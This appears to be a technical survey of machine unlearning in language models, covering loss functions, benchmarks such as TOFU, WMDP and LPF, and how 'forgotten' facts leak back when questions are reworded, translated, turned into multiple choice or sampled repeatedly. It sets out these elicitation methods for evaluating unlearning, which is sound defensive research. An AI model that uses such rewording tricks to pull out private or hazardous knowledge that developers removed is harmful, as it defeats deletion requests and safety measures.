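# Leakage of unlearned knowledge when questions are paraphrased, reformatted or made multiple-choice

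## What unlearning is, and how many ways one fact can be asked for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. With large language models, developers usually do this through a short round of extra training on examples of the unwanted material. Afterward, a model that no longer answers a question in its original wording will often answer when someone rewords it, turns it into a blank to fill in, or offers four options to choose from. Leakage is when an unlearned model gives a correct answer about a fact it should have lost.

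### Why remove knowledge, and why not just retrain

Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites both laws as motivation for unlearning research. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical case, in which a model trained on web text can answer questions about a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Another motive is copyright, since models can recite or retell books whose owners never agreed to it. A third is dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) adds users who withdraw their consent and content policies that change after training.

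How much leakage matters depends on why the information was removed. A publisher who objects to copied passages may be satisfied once the model stops producing them, but someone who wants a home address removed gains very little if the model still reveals it when asked a multiple-choice question.

The clean way to make a model forget data is to train it again from scratch without that data. For language models this is rarely possible. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train, while the paper's unlearning method took about one hour. Deletion requests also tend to arrive one after another, so a developer would have to retrain repeatedly. And the original training data are often unavailable to anyone outside the company, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point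 out in *Position*.

Zhang and colleagues still use retraining to define success. They want the unlearned model to behave like one trained only on the data worth keeping. This retain-only reference model shows how a model responds when it has never learned the facts, and researchers can build one in small experiments. Yao and colleagues set a looser goal, which is that the output should differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer. They accept nonsense strings or blank space when the alternative is harm. A model that replies with white space would therefore meet Yao and colleagues' goal but not Zhang and colleagues'.

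### The forget set and the retain set

Nearly every method works from two collections of examples. The forget set holds the content that the model should lose. The retain set holds examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r]$$

Here $\ell_f$ penalises the model for retaining the unwanted content, $\ell_r$ penalises it for changing its behaviour on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Too much weight on the first term causes over-forgetting, a loss of knowledge or ability outside the forget set. The general ability that unlearning should preserve is called the model's utility.

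Academic test sets include both a forget set and a retain set, but a developer with a real deletion request has to write them, which Maini and colleagues acknowledge is a hard problem. Whoever writes the forget set has to choose a wording for each fact, and often does so without much thought.

### The common objectives

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the current model's probability of $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the model before unlearning.

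Gradient ascent (GA) runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability of the next word; GA lowers it on the forget set by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing it down long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's utility falls to zero and it produces gibberish. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a forget text in which Harry Potter says "Hello. My name is Harry". Penalising the last word damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is" without making it forget the novels.

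GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = L_{\text{GA}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to a model with a utility score of 0.62. The score fell to 0.00 after GA but only to 0.56 after GradDiff, so GradDiff's addition preserved most of the model's utility.

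Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from a standard technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred half and treats the forget answers as rejected:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log(1 + r^{\beta})]$$

Here $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the gradient weakens as $r$ shrinks. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18, so training slows on answers that are already much less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes GA.

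SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, removes the comparison with the original model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a margin that is usually zero. They made the change because NPO removed short answers less well than long ones, which is a drawback when the answer is a year or a surname. It is less clear whether SimNPO fixes this in practice. When Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried both on short factual answers in *Unlearning That Lasts*, NPO removed more than SimNPO.

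Refusal training leaves the true answer alone and teaches a new one. It pairs each forget question with a reply such as "I don't know", written $y_{\text{idk}}$, and then trains in the normal direction:

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Maini and colleagues used a hundred versions of the refusal. This loss only makes the refusal more likely than the true answer at the start of the reply, and does not act on the fact itself. A variant uses full DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original reply as the rejected one.

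RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, works on the model's internal activations and ignores its output words. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$$

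where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its size and $\alpha$ weights the second term. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the first term pushes the activations on forget text towards that random target, and the second holds the activations on retain text to those of the original model.

The training data matter as much as the loss. Refusal training and its DPO variant need a question to refuse, so they run on question-answer pairs. GA and NPO only need a sequence of words. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) treats running text as their usual input, and RMU usually gets running text too. But researchers do this by habit, and the methods don't require it. Maini and colleagues ran GA and GradDiff on question-answer pairs, with the loss on the answer words only, and Singh and colleagues did much the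 same with NPO and SimNPO. Two papers can therefore both report "GA" but use quite different training, so comparing their leakage figures requires first checking what each forget set looked like.

### One fact, six ways

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with the harmless fact that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947. The table lists six ways of stating or asking for this fact, called query forms.

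| Query form | Example | What the model has to output |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Stephen King was born in 1947. | 1947, if the prompt stops before the year |
| Direct question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Paraphrase | What is the year of Stephen King's birth? | 1947 |
| Blank | Stephen King's year of birth is ____. | 1947 |
| Reversed question | Which American horror novelist was born in 1947? | Stephen King |
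| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? A. 1947 B. 1951 C. 1939 D. 1958 | A |

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and unlearning acts on the tokens in its training examples. Suppose a developer applies GA to the statement in the first row. The training lowers the probability of "1947" after words about King's birth. This should carry over fairly well to the direct question, the paraphrase and the blank, which all need the same token. But the multiple-choice item needs the letter "A", and the training never lowered the probability of "A". The model can still link King to 1947 internally and use that link to choose the letter. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, GA and NPO suppressed the right answer much less on multiple-choice items than on blanks.

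Refusal training fails for a different reason. It teaches the model to decline prompts that look like questions about King. A fill-in-the-blank prompt looks less like a question, and a multiple-choice item even less, so the cue to refuse gets weaker although the model still has the fact. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of refusal training weakened in that order.

The reversed question is harder to reason about. GA on the statement lowers the chance of "1947" given King's name, but the reversed question depends on the chance of King's name given the year, which the loss does not directly change. It is also awkward to write, because many novelists were born in 1947 and a fair version has to add enough detail to single out one person without giving away the answer.

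A multiple-choice prompt contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. With four options, a model that knows nothing will still pick the right letter a quarter of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact survived unlearning, and a tester needs many questions and a reference model trained only on the retained data to tell knowledge from luck.

The argument about letters does not apply in the same way to RMU, since the method never targets particular output words. A reworded prompt should set off RMU's disturbance only if it produces activations close enough to those of the forget text, and whether it does has to be tested.

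### How the problem came to light

In the first widely known case, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a generic replacement ("Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts"), and trained the model to continue the original text roughly as it would have continued the generic version. The method seemed to work. When asked who Harry Potter was, the new model described a British actor, writer and director, and its scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

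Their main evidence was a measure called Familiarity, in which GPT-4 judged how much knowledge of the books the model showed when it continued Potter-related prompts. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues noted that an earlier study had already found Potter knowledge left in the model, and they asked whether unlearning in general carries over to other phrasings and questions.

A month later Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Potter model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The unlearned model scored 77% below the original on Familiarity, and it still scored lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. They then wrote 1,239 trivia questions about the books with GPT-4's help and asked them in two forms. When the model had to choose between two options and answer only "A" or "B", most of the gap between the unlearned and the original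 model disappeared. When it gave a short answer in its own words, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.

Lynch and colleagues suggest that the two-option result arose partly because the model never had to produce a word from the Potter books, which its training had discouraged. The letter "A" in the King example works the same way. This cannot explain the short answers, though, because naming a character or a spell does use those words. The better explanation there is probably that the training changed how the model continues a story, while trivia asks it to answer questions. The study tested only one model, used GPT-4 both to write the trivia and to grade the short answers, and had no version of Llama that had never seen the books for comparison. Even so, a gap that is large on one task and absent on another is hard to explain if the knowledge is gone.

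### The test sets that recur

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that two test sets, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the evaluations. *ICCU* (2026) still uses both.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning by Maini and colleagues, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors appear in no other training data, a retain-only reference model, which never saw the authors to be forgotten, takes little compute to train.

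RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets 200 famous real people whom the model learned about in its original training. It has 13,131 questions, and its forget data consists of paragraphs of text.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy by Li and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A low score on it does not show how a model would respond to an open-ended question on the same subject.

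LPF (Less Prominent Facts), which Singh and colleagues called LKF in its first version, has 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions on five niche historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. All the questions are open-ended, and the answers are specific dates, names or places, so lucky guesses are rare.

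## Setting up the test: facts, reference models and scores

Published test sets come with questions, but someone handling a real deletion request usually has only a document and has to turn it into questions before testing. How they do this can greatly change the measured leakage.

### Listing the facts

The tester first splits the text into atomic facts, each small enough for one question to test. The usual format is a triple, which names two things and the relation between them, as in (Stephen King, born in, 1947). With a list of triples, the tester can measure how much of the text the questions cover.

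*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts how many facts are covered by the test questions in MUSE, a benchmark that tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. An extraction model extracted 24,763 triples from the news and 41,123 from the books. A triple counted as covered if both its subject and its object appeared in MUSE's 100 test questions. The questions covered 193 of the news triples (0.8%) and 2,922 of the book triples (7.1%).

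These percentages are rough. Matching names alone overstates coverage, because a question that mentions Harry and Hogwarts may be about a link other than the one in the triple. The researchers also checked a sample of the triples by hand and found that only 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples were accurate. But even if all the inaccurate triples were among those MUSE missed, removing them would raise coverage only to about 1% for news and 12% for books.

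Jiang and colleagues then had a language model write about four questions for every news fact, 69,609 in all. They graded replies with an entailment model, which judges whether a reply implies the reference answer. On MUSE's own questions, NPO with a retain term cut the number of correct answers from 19 to 6. On the larger set it cut them from 23,605 to 21,571, or by less than a tenth. The researchers stress that they found thousands of leaks where MUSE found a handful, but they asked about 700 times as many questions. The difference in the proportional fall is better evidence that the small set made the method look more effective than it was. Their tables give no count for a retain-only model, so some of those 21,571 answers may be guesses.

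The forget text and the retain text often share facts, which the model is supposed to keep. Jiang and colleagues dropped every triple that appeared in both, which removed about a third of each list. After NPO, the model answered roughly 54% of the dropped news questions correctly and 31% of the others, so leaving them in would have made the method look worse than it was. This step also matters for MUSE, where only 473 of the 2,922 book facts covered by its questions were absent from the retain text. Exact matching will miss shared facts that are worded differently in the two texts, so it is still worth reading quickly through the remaining list.

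### Keeping the facts that the original model knew

If the original model couldn't answer a question, the unlearned model's failure on it isn't evidence of forgetting. In the LPF tests by Singh and colleagues, the original model, a small version of Llama 3.2, could not answer 24 of the 100 forget questions under any wording. Those 24 would count as forgotten for every unlearning method, however poor. It is therefore best to run the whole test on the original model first and discard the questions it gets wrong.

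This check has to cover every form in the test. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that an original model answered 98.6% of direct questions about famous people but 84.1% of questions that took three steps, such as naming the author of the book whose main character looks after the Overlook Hotel in winter. A tester who had checked only the direct questions would mistake some failures the original model already had for forgetting. Comparisons between forms should therefore use only the facts that the original model gets right in every form. These are the facts the model knew best, and they may be harder to remove than the rest.

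Checking whether a model can access a fact requires a threshold when the score is a probability. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts in one language and then tested 174 combinations of language and script. They counted a language as having sufficient access if the right answer had a probability of at least 0.10 and fine-tuning had raised that probability by at least 0.05. Only about half the languages passed when question and answer were both in the tested language.

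Shah and colleagues avoid much of the problem by building the questions from the model's own answers. Before unlearning, they ask it an open question about the target, such as "Who is Stephen King?", and a language model turns the reply into triples. They then ask the same kind of question about new names in the replies, for up to three levels, following up fewer names at each level. They also use the model to decide which facts should disappear along with the target and which names refer to the same thing. They write questions from the triples and keep only those that the original model answers correctly.

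For a typical person in RWKU, this procedure produced about 58 names at the first level and 141 by the third, and took between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model. A tester makes these calls once for each model and person, and can then reuse the questions for every unlearning method. The procedure recovered about 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's without using either benchmark.

This method missed a third of TOFU, which is a reason not to rely on it alone. A model can leave out facts it knows when answering an open question, and Shah and colleagues say the method struggles with obscure material such as the expert knowledge in WMDP. Two runs can also give different lists. Extracting triples from the document, on the other hand, lists facts that the model never learned. The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses, so it is better to use both if there is time.

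Neither list will cover everything a reader could infer from the text, which matters if the request is to forget a subject and not just a document. To test for this, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated new text in *The Erasure Illusion*. They simulated light training on the forget set, sampled passages that this made more probable, and altered them until they differed clearly from the originals. They then applied seven common unlearning measures to both texts. In 61.1% of cases, the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the new text mostly looked less forgotten. Whether that counts as failure depends on the request. Someone who wants their own records deleted may not care about text that merely resembles them, but a laboratory removing weapons knowledge probably does.

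### Writing the test forms

A test question in a form that also appeared in the forget set measures whether training worked on its own examples. Measuring leakage requires question forms held out of training, and the simplest way to get them is to have one model write the training questions and another write the test questions.

For LPF, Singh and colleagues used different models to write the test and training rewordings. Qwen2.5, Phi-3.5 and Mistral each wrote five rewordings of every forget question for the test, and Phi-4-mini wrote those for training. The two sets are less independent than they look, because Phi-3.5 and Phi-4-mini come from the same model family and all four models received the same instruction. Different models can also produce the same sentence, so it helps to compare the two lists and delete duplicates. Reading a sample also helps, because a rewording that changes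 the meaning or gives away the answer will distort the score.

Models left to reword freely may also repeat the same few changes. Skow and colleagues instead worked from a linguists' list of 25 kinds of paraphrase, such as changing a modal verb or turning a question into a request, and produced examples of each. This takes more effort, but it shows which kinds of change the test covers.

### Residual access

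Suppose that after unlearning a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.30. That number means little until the tester knows what the original model scored and what a model that had never seen the facts would score. Skow and colleagues combine the three in one figure, residual access:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

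Here $p_{\text{reference}}$ comes from the retain-only reference model. If the original model scored 0.90 and the reference model 0.05, then

$$R = \frac{0.30 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = \frac{0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.29$$

so 29% of the gap is still there. An R of 0 matches the reference model, and an R of 1 means that unlearning removed nothing.

R can also fall below zero. If unlearning pushes the probability to 0.00 in the same example, R is about −0.06, because the model gives the right answer less probability than a model that never learned the fact would. In the language study, GradDiff had an average R of about −0.1 on questions and answers in other languages. Zhang and colleagues want the unlearned model to match the retain-only one, so by their standard a negative R is also an error. It could in principle help someone work out which facts the developer tried to remove.

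The formula becomes unstable when the original and reference scores are close. With scores of 0.12 and 0.08, a change of 0.02 in the unlearned model's score changes R by 0.5. Skow and colleagues average the probabilities for each form over all the facts before dividing, which stops a few such facts from dominating.

Getting a reference model at all is the harder problem. Skow and colleagues trained a retain-only reference for each of their 103 fine-tuned models, which was feasible because they had added the facts themselves by fine-tuning. For facts learned in a model's original training, someone would have to repeat that training without them. Jia and colleagues left out measures that depend on a reference model because of the cost. Without one, a tester can still report the original and unlearned models' scores side by side, but can't say how much of the remaining score comes from guessing.

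### Comparing methods after equal forgetting

Leakage figures for two unlearning methods are hard to compare if one was run for longer. A model trained for too long may leak nothing because it produces gibberish, while another may seem to keep its abilities because it has barely started to forget.

Skow and colleagues deal with this by stopping every method at the same point on the form it trained on. They save the model at frequent intervals and calculate its progress, which is the share of the gap between the original and the reference model that training has closed:

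$$\text{Progress}_t = \frac{p_{\text{original}} - p_t}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

They also add a tiny constant to the denominator so it is never zero. Training ends at the first saved model whose progress averages at least 95% over the languages in the forget set, with none below 90%. In the example above, a model trained on a single form would stop once the answer's probability reached about 0.09. The 90% minimum is needed because an average can hide low progress in one language. Progress of 100%, 100% and 85% on three languages averages 95%, for example, but the model still has a good deal to forget in the third.

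The rule works just as well for query forms as for languages. When it was used for training in one language, SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU removed 97%, 100% and 100% of the gap on the trained questions, respectively. Any large difference between the methods on held-out forms must then come from how well the forgetting carried over.

This shows only which method spreads its forgetting best at a given depth, so a developer who plans to train past the 95% mark should test the final model as well. The match also depends on the measure used, and two models with equal answer probabilities can still write quite different replies.

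### Choosing a score

Answer probability is the easiest measure to compute. The tester feeds the model the question and then the correct answer one token at a time, and records the probability the model assigns to each answer token. No reply needs grading, and the score picks up small changes that would not show in the output. However, the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, and the score covers only one wording of the answer. A model that would output "in the year 1947" may get a low score for "1947" while still revealing the year.

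ROUGE counts the words that a model's written reply shares with the reference answer. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both, allowing gaps. Singh and colleagues show that it can score a wrong reply above a correct one. When the reference is "The capital of France is Paris," the correct reply "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, while the wrong reply "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83.

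How far word-overlap scores mislead depends on the kind of answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses ROUGE for MUSE's news questions, where the reference answers are a few key words. It avoids ROUGE for TOFU, whose answers are whole sentences, because a reply can repeat most of the sentence and get the one important detail wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested one NPO model on 69,609 news questions and counted 3,780 leaks when they required the reply to contain every word of the reference answer, but 21,571 when they used the entailment model on the same questions.

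Changing the measure can also change how unlearning methods rank. On RWKU's open questions, GradDiff did slightly better than JensUn (Singh and colleagues' own method) under ROUGE, but much worse when a model judged the answers and every rewording of a question counted. Both the scoring method and the wordings changed, so the switch from ROUGE may not explain the whole difference.

The alternative is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask whether the reply is correct. Singh and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and allow it to answer only yes or no. The judge counts a reply as correct if it refuses to answer but still reveals the key name, which is the right rule for a leakage test.

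The judge needs checking too. Singh and colleagues showed six people 360 replies to LPF questions, along with the judge's verdicts, and asked whether each verdict was right. All six gave the same response for 96.7% of the replies, and pairs of them agreed 97.8% of the time on average. These percentages measure how often the people agreed with one another, not how often they agreed with the judge. A separate chart shows their agreement with the judge, which the researchers describe as close. Since the six could see each verdict before giving their own view, they may have been inclined to accept it.

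Other studies have compared judges with each other. *REDaCT* (2026) had two judge models sort 100 TOFU replies into four categories, and they agreed on 94. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.907, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *GRACE* (2026), three judge models agreed well on five of six scores but poorly on one for the quality of a reply's deviation from the true answer. Singh and colleagues' scores moved by at most one point when they switched to a newer Gemini model. But two models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace a check by people.

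Long answers need finer scoring, because a reply may reveal two facts out of five. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) uses a fixed list of facts for each question, leaving out any that the question already contains, and scores the share that the reply gets right. It averages within each question first, so that long answers don't count for more. Two annotators agreed on 93% of 4,000 scoring decisions, though they were the study's own authors and had help from GPT-5.6. For short factual answers, a yes-or-no judge should be enough, with perhaps a few hundred replies checked by hand.

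### Sampling more than one reply

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. This makes results repeatable, but it can hide answers to which the model still gives substantial probability. Suppose that after unlearning the model gives "1951" a probability of 0.40 and the true answer, "1947", a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding will produce 1951 every time. A deployed chatbot usually samples from the probabilities, so it would say 1947 about three times in ten, and someone who asked ten times would almost certainly see it. Reisizadeh and colleagues add that the first token matters most, because once the model produces the first token of the forgotten answer, it often produces the rest with high confidence.

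Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

where $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$. Drawing exactly $k$ replies and taking the best gives a noisy estimate. They therefore draw $n = 200$ replies per question and calculate the average over every possible group of $k$. If replies are simply right or wrong and $c$ of the 200 are right, this comes to

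$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With five right replies out of 200, leak@1 is 2.5% and leak@64 is 86%.

The table gives some of their results on TOFU with a small Llama model, using the entailment score and unrestricted sampling. The last two columns apply the residual-access formula to the same scores.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | R at k = 1 | R at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |
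| Retain-only reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 to 0.745, but the reference model, which never saw these authors, also reaches 0.622 because 128 attempts allow many correct guesses. After correcting for this, NPO's residual access rises from 0.31 to 0.47, so repeated sampling does bring out extra knowledge, but much less than the raw scores suggest. The last row shows a method that Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to withstand repeated sampling. They present its near-zero leakage as a success, and it may be one for dangerous knowledge, but a model that had never learned the facts would guess the right answer much more often.

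Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. With both at 0.2, taking more samples hardly increased leakage on TOFU, and raising top-p had more effect than raising temperature. A sensible test uses the deployed product's settings and, if users can change them, also the highest temperature and top-p allowed.

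### The worst-case rule and lucky answers

Testing a fact in 15 forms gives 15 results that have to be combined. An average suits questions about typical users. For deletion, Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every form, because one form that works is enough to expose the fact. The worst-case forget accuracy is the share of facts for which at least one form draws the right answer. They ask each of the 15 rewordings alone and again after three unrelated retain-set questions. Under this rule, several methods that had seemed to work on LPF and RWKU turned out to leak. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adopts the same rule. Both studies use the average for the retain set, where failing on one clumsy rewording shouldn't count as lost knowledge.

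The rule has the same weakness as repeated sampling, because each extra form is another chance to be lucky. If an ignorant model has a probability $q$ of getting any one form right, and the $m$ forms are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

If a model that doesn't know a fact has a 5% chance of answering each form of the question correctly, it has a $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%, chance of getting at least one of 15 forms right. More than half the facts would then seem to have leaked from a model that knew none of them. The problem is far worse with yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets at least one of five forms right 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues criticise TOFU for containing many yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice questions have a milder version of the problem.

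In practice the forms are not independent. A model that wrongly gives 1951 as King's birth year will probably do so however the question is worded, so the true figure usually lies between 5% and 54%. The formula alone gives no good way to work it out.

The missing number comes from a retain-only reference model, tested on the same forms and scored by the same worst-case rule. If the reference model scores 54%, the original 98% and the unlearned model 60%, then R is (0.60 − 0.54) / (0.98 − 0.54), or about 0.14, and most of the apparent leakage was luck. The tester has to take the worst case for each model before subtracting, because subtracting a 5% guessing rate from the final 60% would leave nearly all the luck in the score.

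Even then, a high reference score makes real leakage hard to detect. With only 100 facts, a gap between 54% and 60% is within the range of chance. It is better to ask questions that are hard to guess, as LPF does. If an ignorant model has a 0.1% chance of guessing the answer to each form, its chance of getting at least one of 15 forms right is only about 1.5%. LPF has no retain-only model, because its facts come from the model's original training, so its worst-case scores depend on this choice of questions. Some facts are too easy to guess. Whether a named person has a criminal record is a yes-or-no question, so a worst-case score on it would be meaningless without a reference model. The tester would have to ask for something more specific, such as the offence or the year.

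## Testing with reworded questions and other languages

Rewording a question doesn't change its answer, so it is the mildest test of whether a model has lost a fact or has only stopped answering one wording of the question. In published results, leakage ranges from almost none to nearly as many correct answers as the model gave before unlearning. Translation changes the question more, since a question in Hindi script may share no tokens with its English version.

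### Fifteen wordings instead of one

Singh and colleagues scored their LPF models on the original wording of each question and under the worst-case rule, which uses 15 rewordings. Half of the prompts begin with question-answer pairs from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer. Training made five passes through the forget questions and included no rewordings. After unlearning, measured accuracy was up to 43 percentage points higher under the worst-case rule than on the original wording, with the largest increase for RMU.

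The original model's score also rose, from 45% to 76%, so part of such a rise is unrelated to unlearning. A small model often contains a fact but fails to produce it in response to one particular wording, and more attempts bring it out.

The 12 points left after subtracting 31 from 43 would still understate how much of the rise is due to unlearning. If unlearning had removed half the facts, only the other half could benefit from better questions, and the expected rise would be about 15 points. A 43-point rise also means that RMU's worst-case score was at least 43%, more than half of the original model's 76%.

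Dividing the unlearned model's score by the original model's score under the same rule gives a fairer comparison. The table shows this ratio for RWKU's open questions, each of which Singh and colleagues reworded in nine ways.

| Model | One wording | Worst case | Rise (points) | Share of original's score, one wording | Share of original's score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 78.6% | 17.5 | 100% | 100% |
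| GA | 40.5% | 68.7% | 28.2 | 66% | 87% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% | 26.0 | 40% | 64% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% | 13.8 | 46% | 53% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 22.1% | 22.1 | 0% | 28% |

The last two columns would match if rewording only drew more answers out of any model. They nearly match for DPO, so most of its rise comes from better questioning. For NPO, GA and GradDiff, the share rises by 20 points or more, which is leakage that the single wording missed. JensUn had the smallest rise among the unlearned models, at 6 points. RWKU has no retain-only reference model, so these shares include lucky guesses as well as knowledge.

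Results differed on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions. When Singh and colleagues reworded them, the original model's score rose by 32.6 points, from 58.4% to 91.0%, a larger rise than with GA, GradDiff, DPO or NPO. As a share of the original model's score, NPO's score rose only from 58% to 61%, and DPO's fell slightly. Almost all of NPO's 21.7-point rise therefore came from better questioning.

Putting the retain-set pairs before the reworded questions increased leakage. On the open questions, NPO's model answered 42.0% correctly under at least one bare rewording and 49.6% under at least one that followed the pairs. The original model's score rose from 74.0% to 76.3%, so the pairs helped the unlearned model more. With GradDiff, 11.5% of the facts leaked through bare rewordings and 12.4% through rewordings that followed the pairs, but only about 2% leaked both ways. This small overlap suggests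 that testing more wordings would have revealed more leaks.

RWKU already includes adversarial questions, some of them reworded or translated. The NPO model scored 35.3% on them, well below its worst-case score of 50.4%, partly because the adversarial score is an average.

Longer training closed much of the gap on LPF. After 60 passes through the forget questions, again with no rewordings, the worst-case score was 0% for GradDiff, 3% for NPO, 19% for RMU and 29% for SimNPO. Rewording recovered little knowledge from the GradDiff and NPO models, although both had become much worse at ordinary conversation. RMU and SimNPO still leaked, so short training cannot fully explain the leakage.

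### One rewording per question on TOFU

Other researchers write a single new version of each question and compare the two scores, so the score can fall as well as rise. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used a GPT model to reword the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set and tested them on a small Llama model. The original model answered 82.5% of the questions correctly in their usual wording but only 50.0% in the new one, probably because it had learned each invented fact from a single wording.

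The original model's drop to 50.0% on the new wording affects how the unlearned models' scores should be read. BLUR, a method that treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimisation problems, scored 36.0% on the usual wording and 49.0% on the new one. Compared with the original model, it had removed more than half of the knowledge under the usual wording but almost none under the new one. Primal-dual unlearning (PDU), which maximises forgetting while keeping retain-set performance above a limit, rose from 8.3% to 36.7%, or from 10% to 73% of the original model's score.

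The nine other training variants tested on both wordings leaked very little, answering between 0.5% and 2.5% of the reworded questions. Choi and colleagues had tuned every method on the usual wording and changed nothing before the reworded test, so the low scores don't come from tuning on the reworded questions.

The two groups differ in how far they had forgotten the answers to questions in their usual wording. The nine variants had a ROUGE score of 0.02 or less on that wording, compared with 0.17 for PDU and 0.28 for BLUR. Together with the LPF results, this suggests that rewording brings back the most forgotten knowledge when unlearning stops early. The evidence is thin, though, because the nine variants are closely related and the test had only 40 questions.

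Light forgetting also explains much of what Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found in *Erasing Without Remembering*. They argue that existing methods erase only the exact expressions in the forget set, and they tested 13 methods on Llama-2-7B to support this. On TOFU's 5% forget set, the model unlearned with GA still gave the right answer an average probability of 60% when the question was reworded, compared with 12% for the retain-only reference model.

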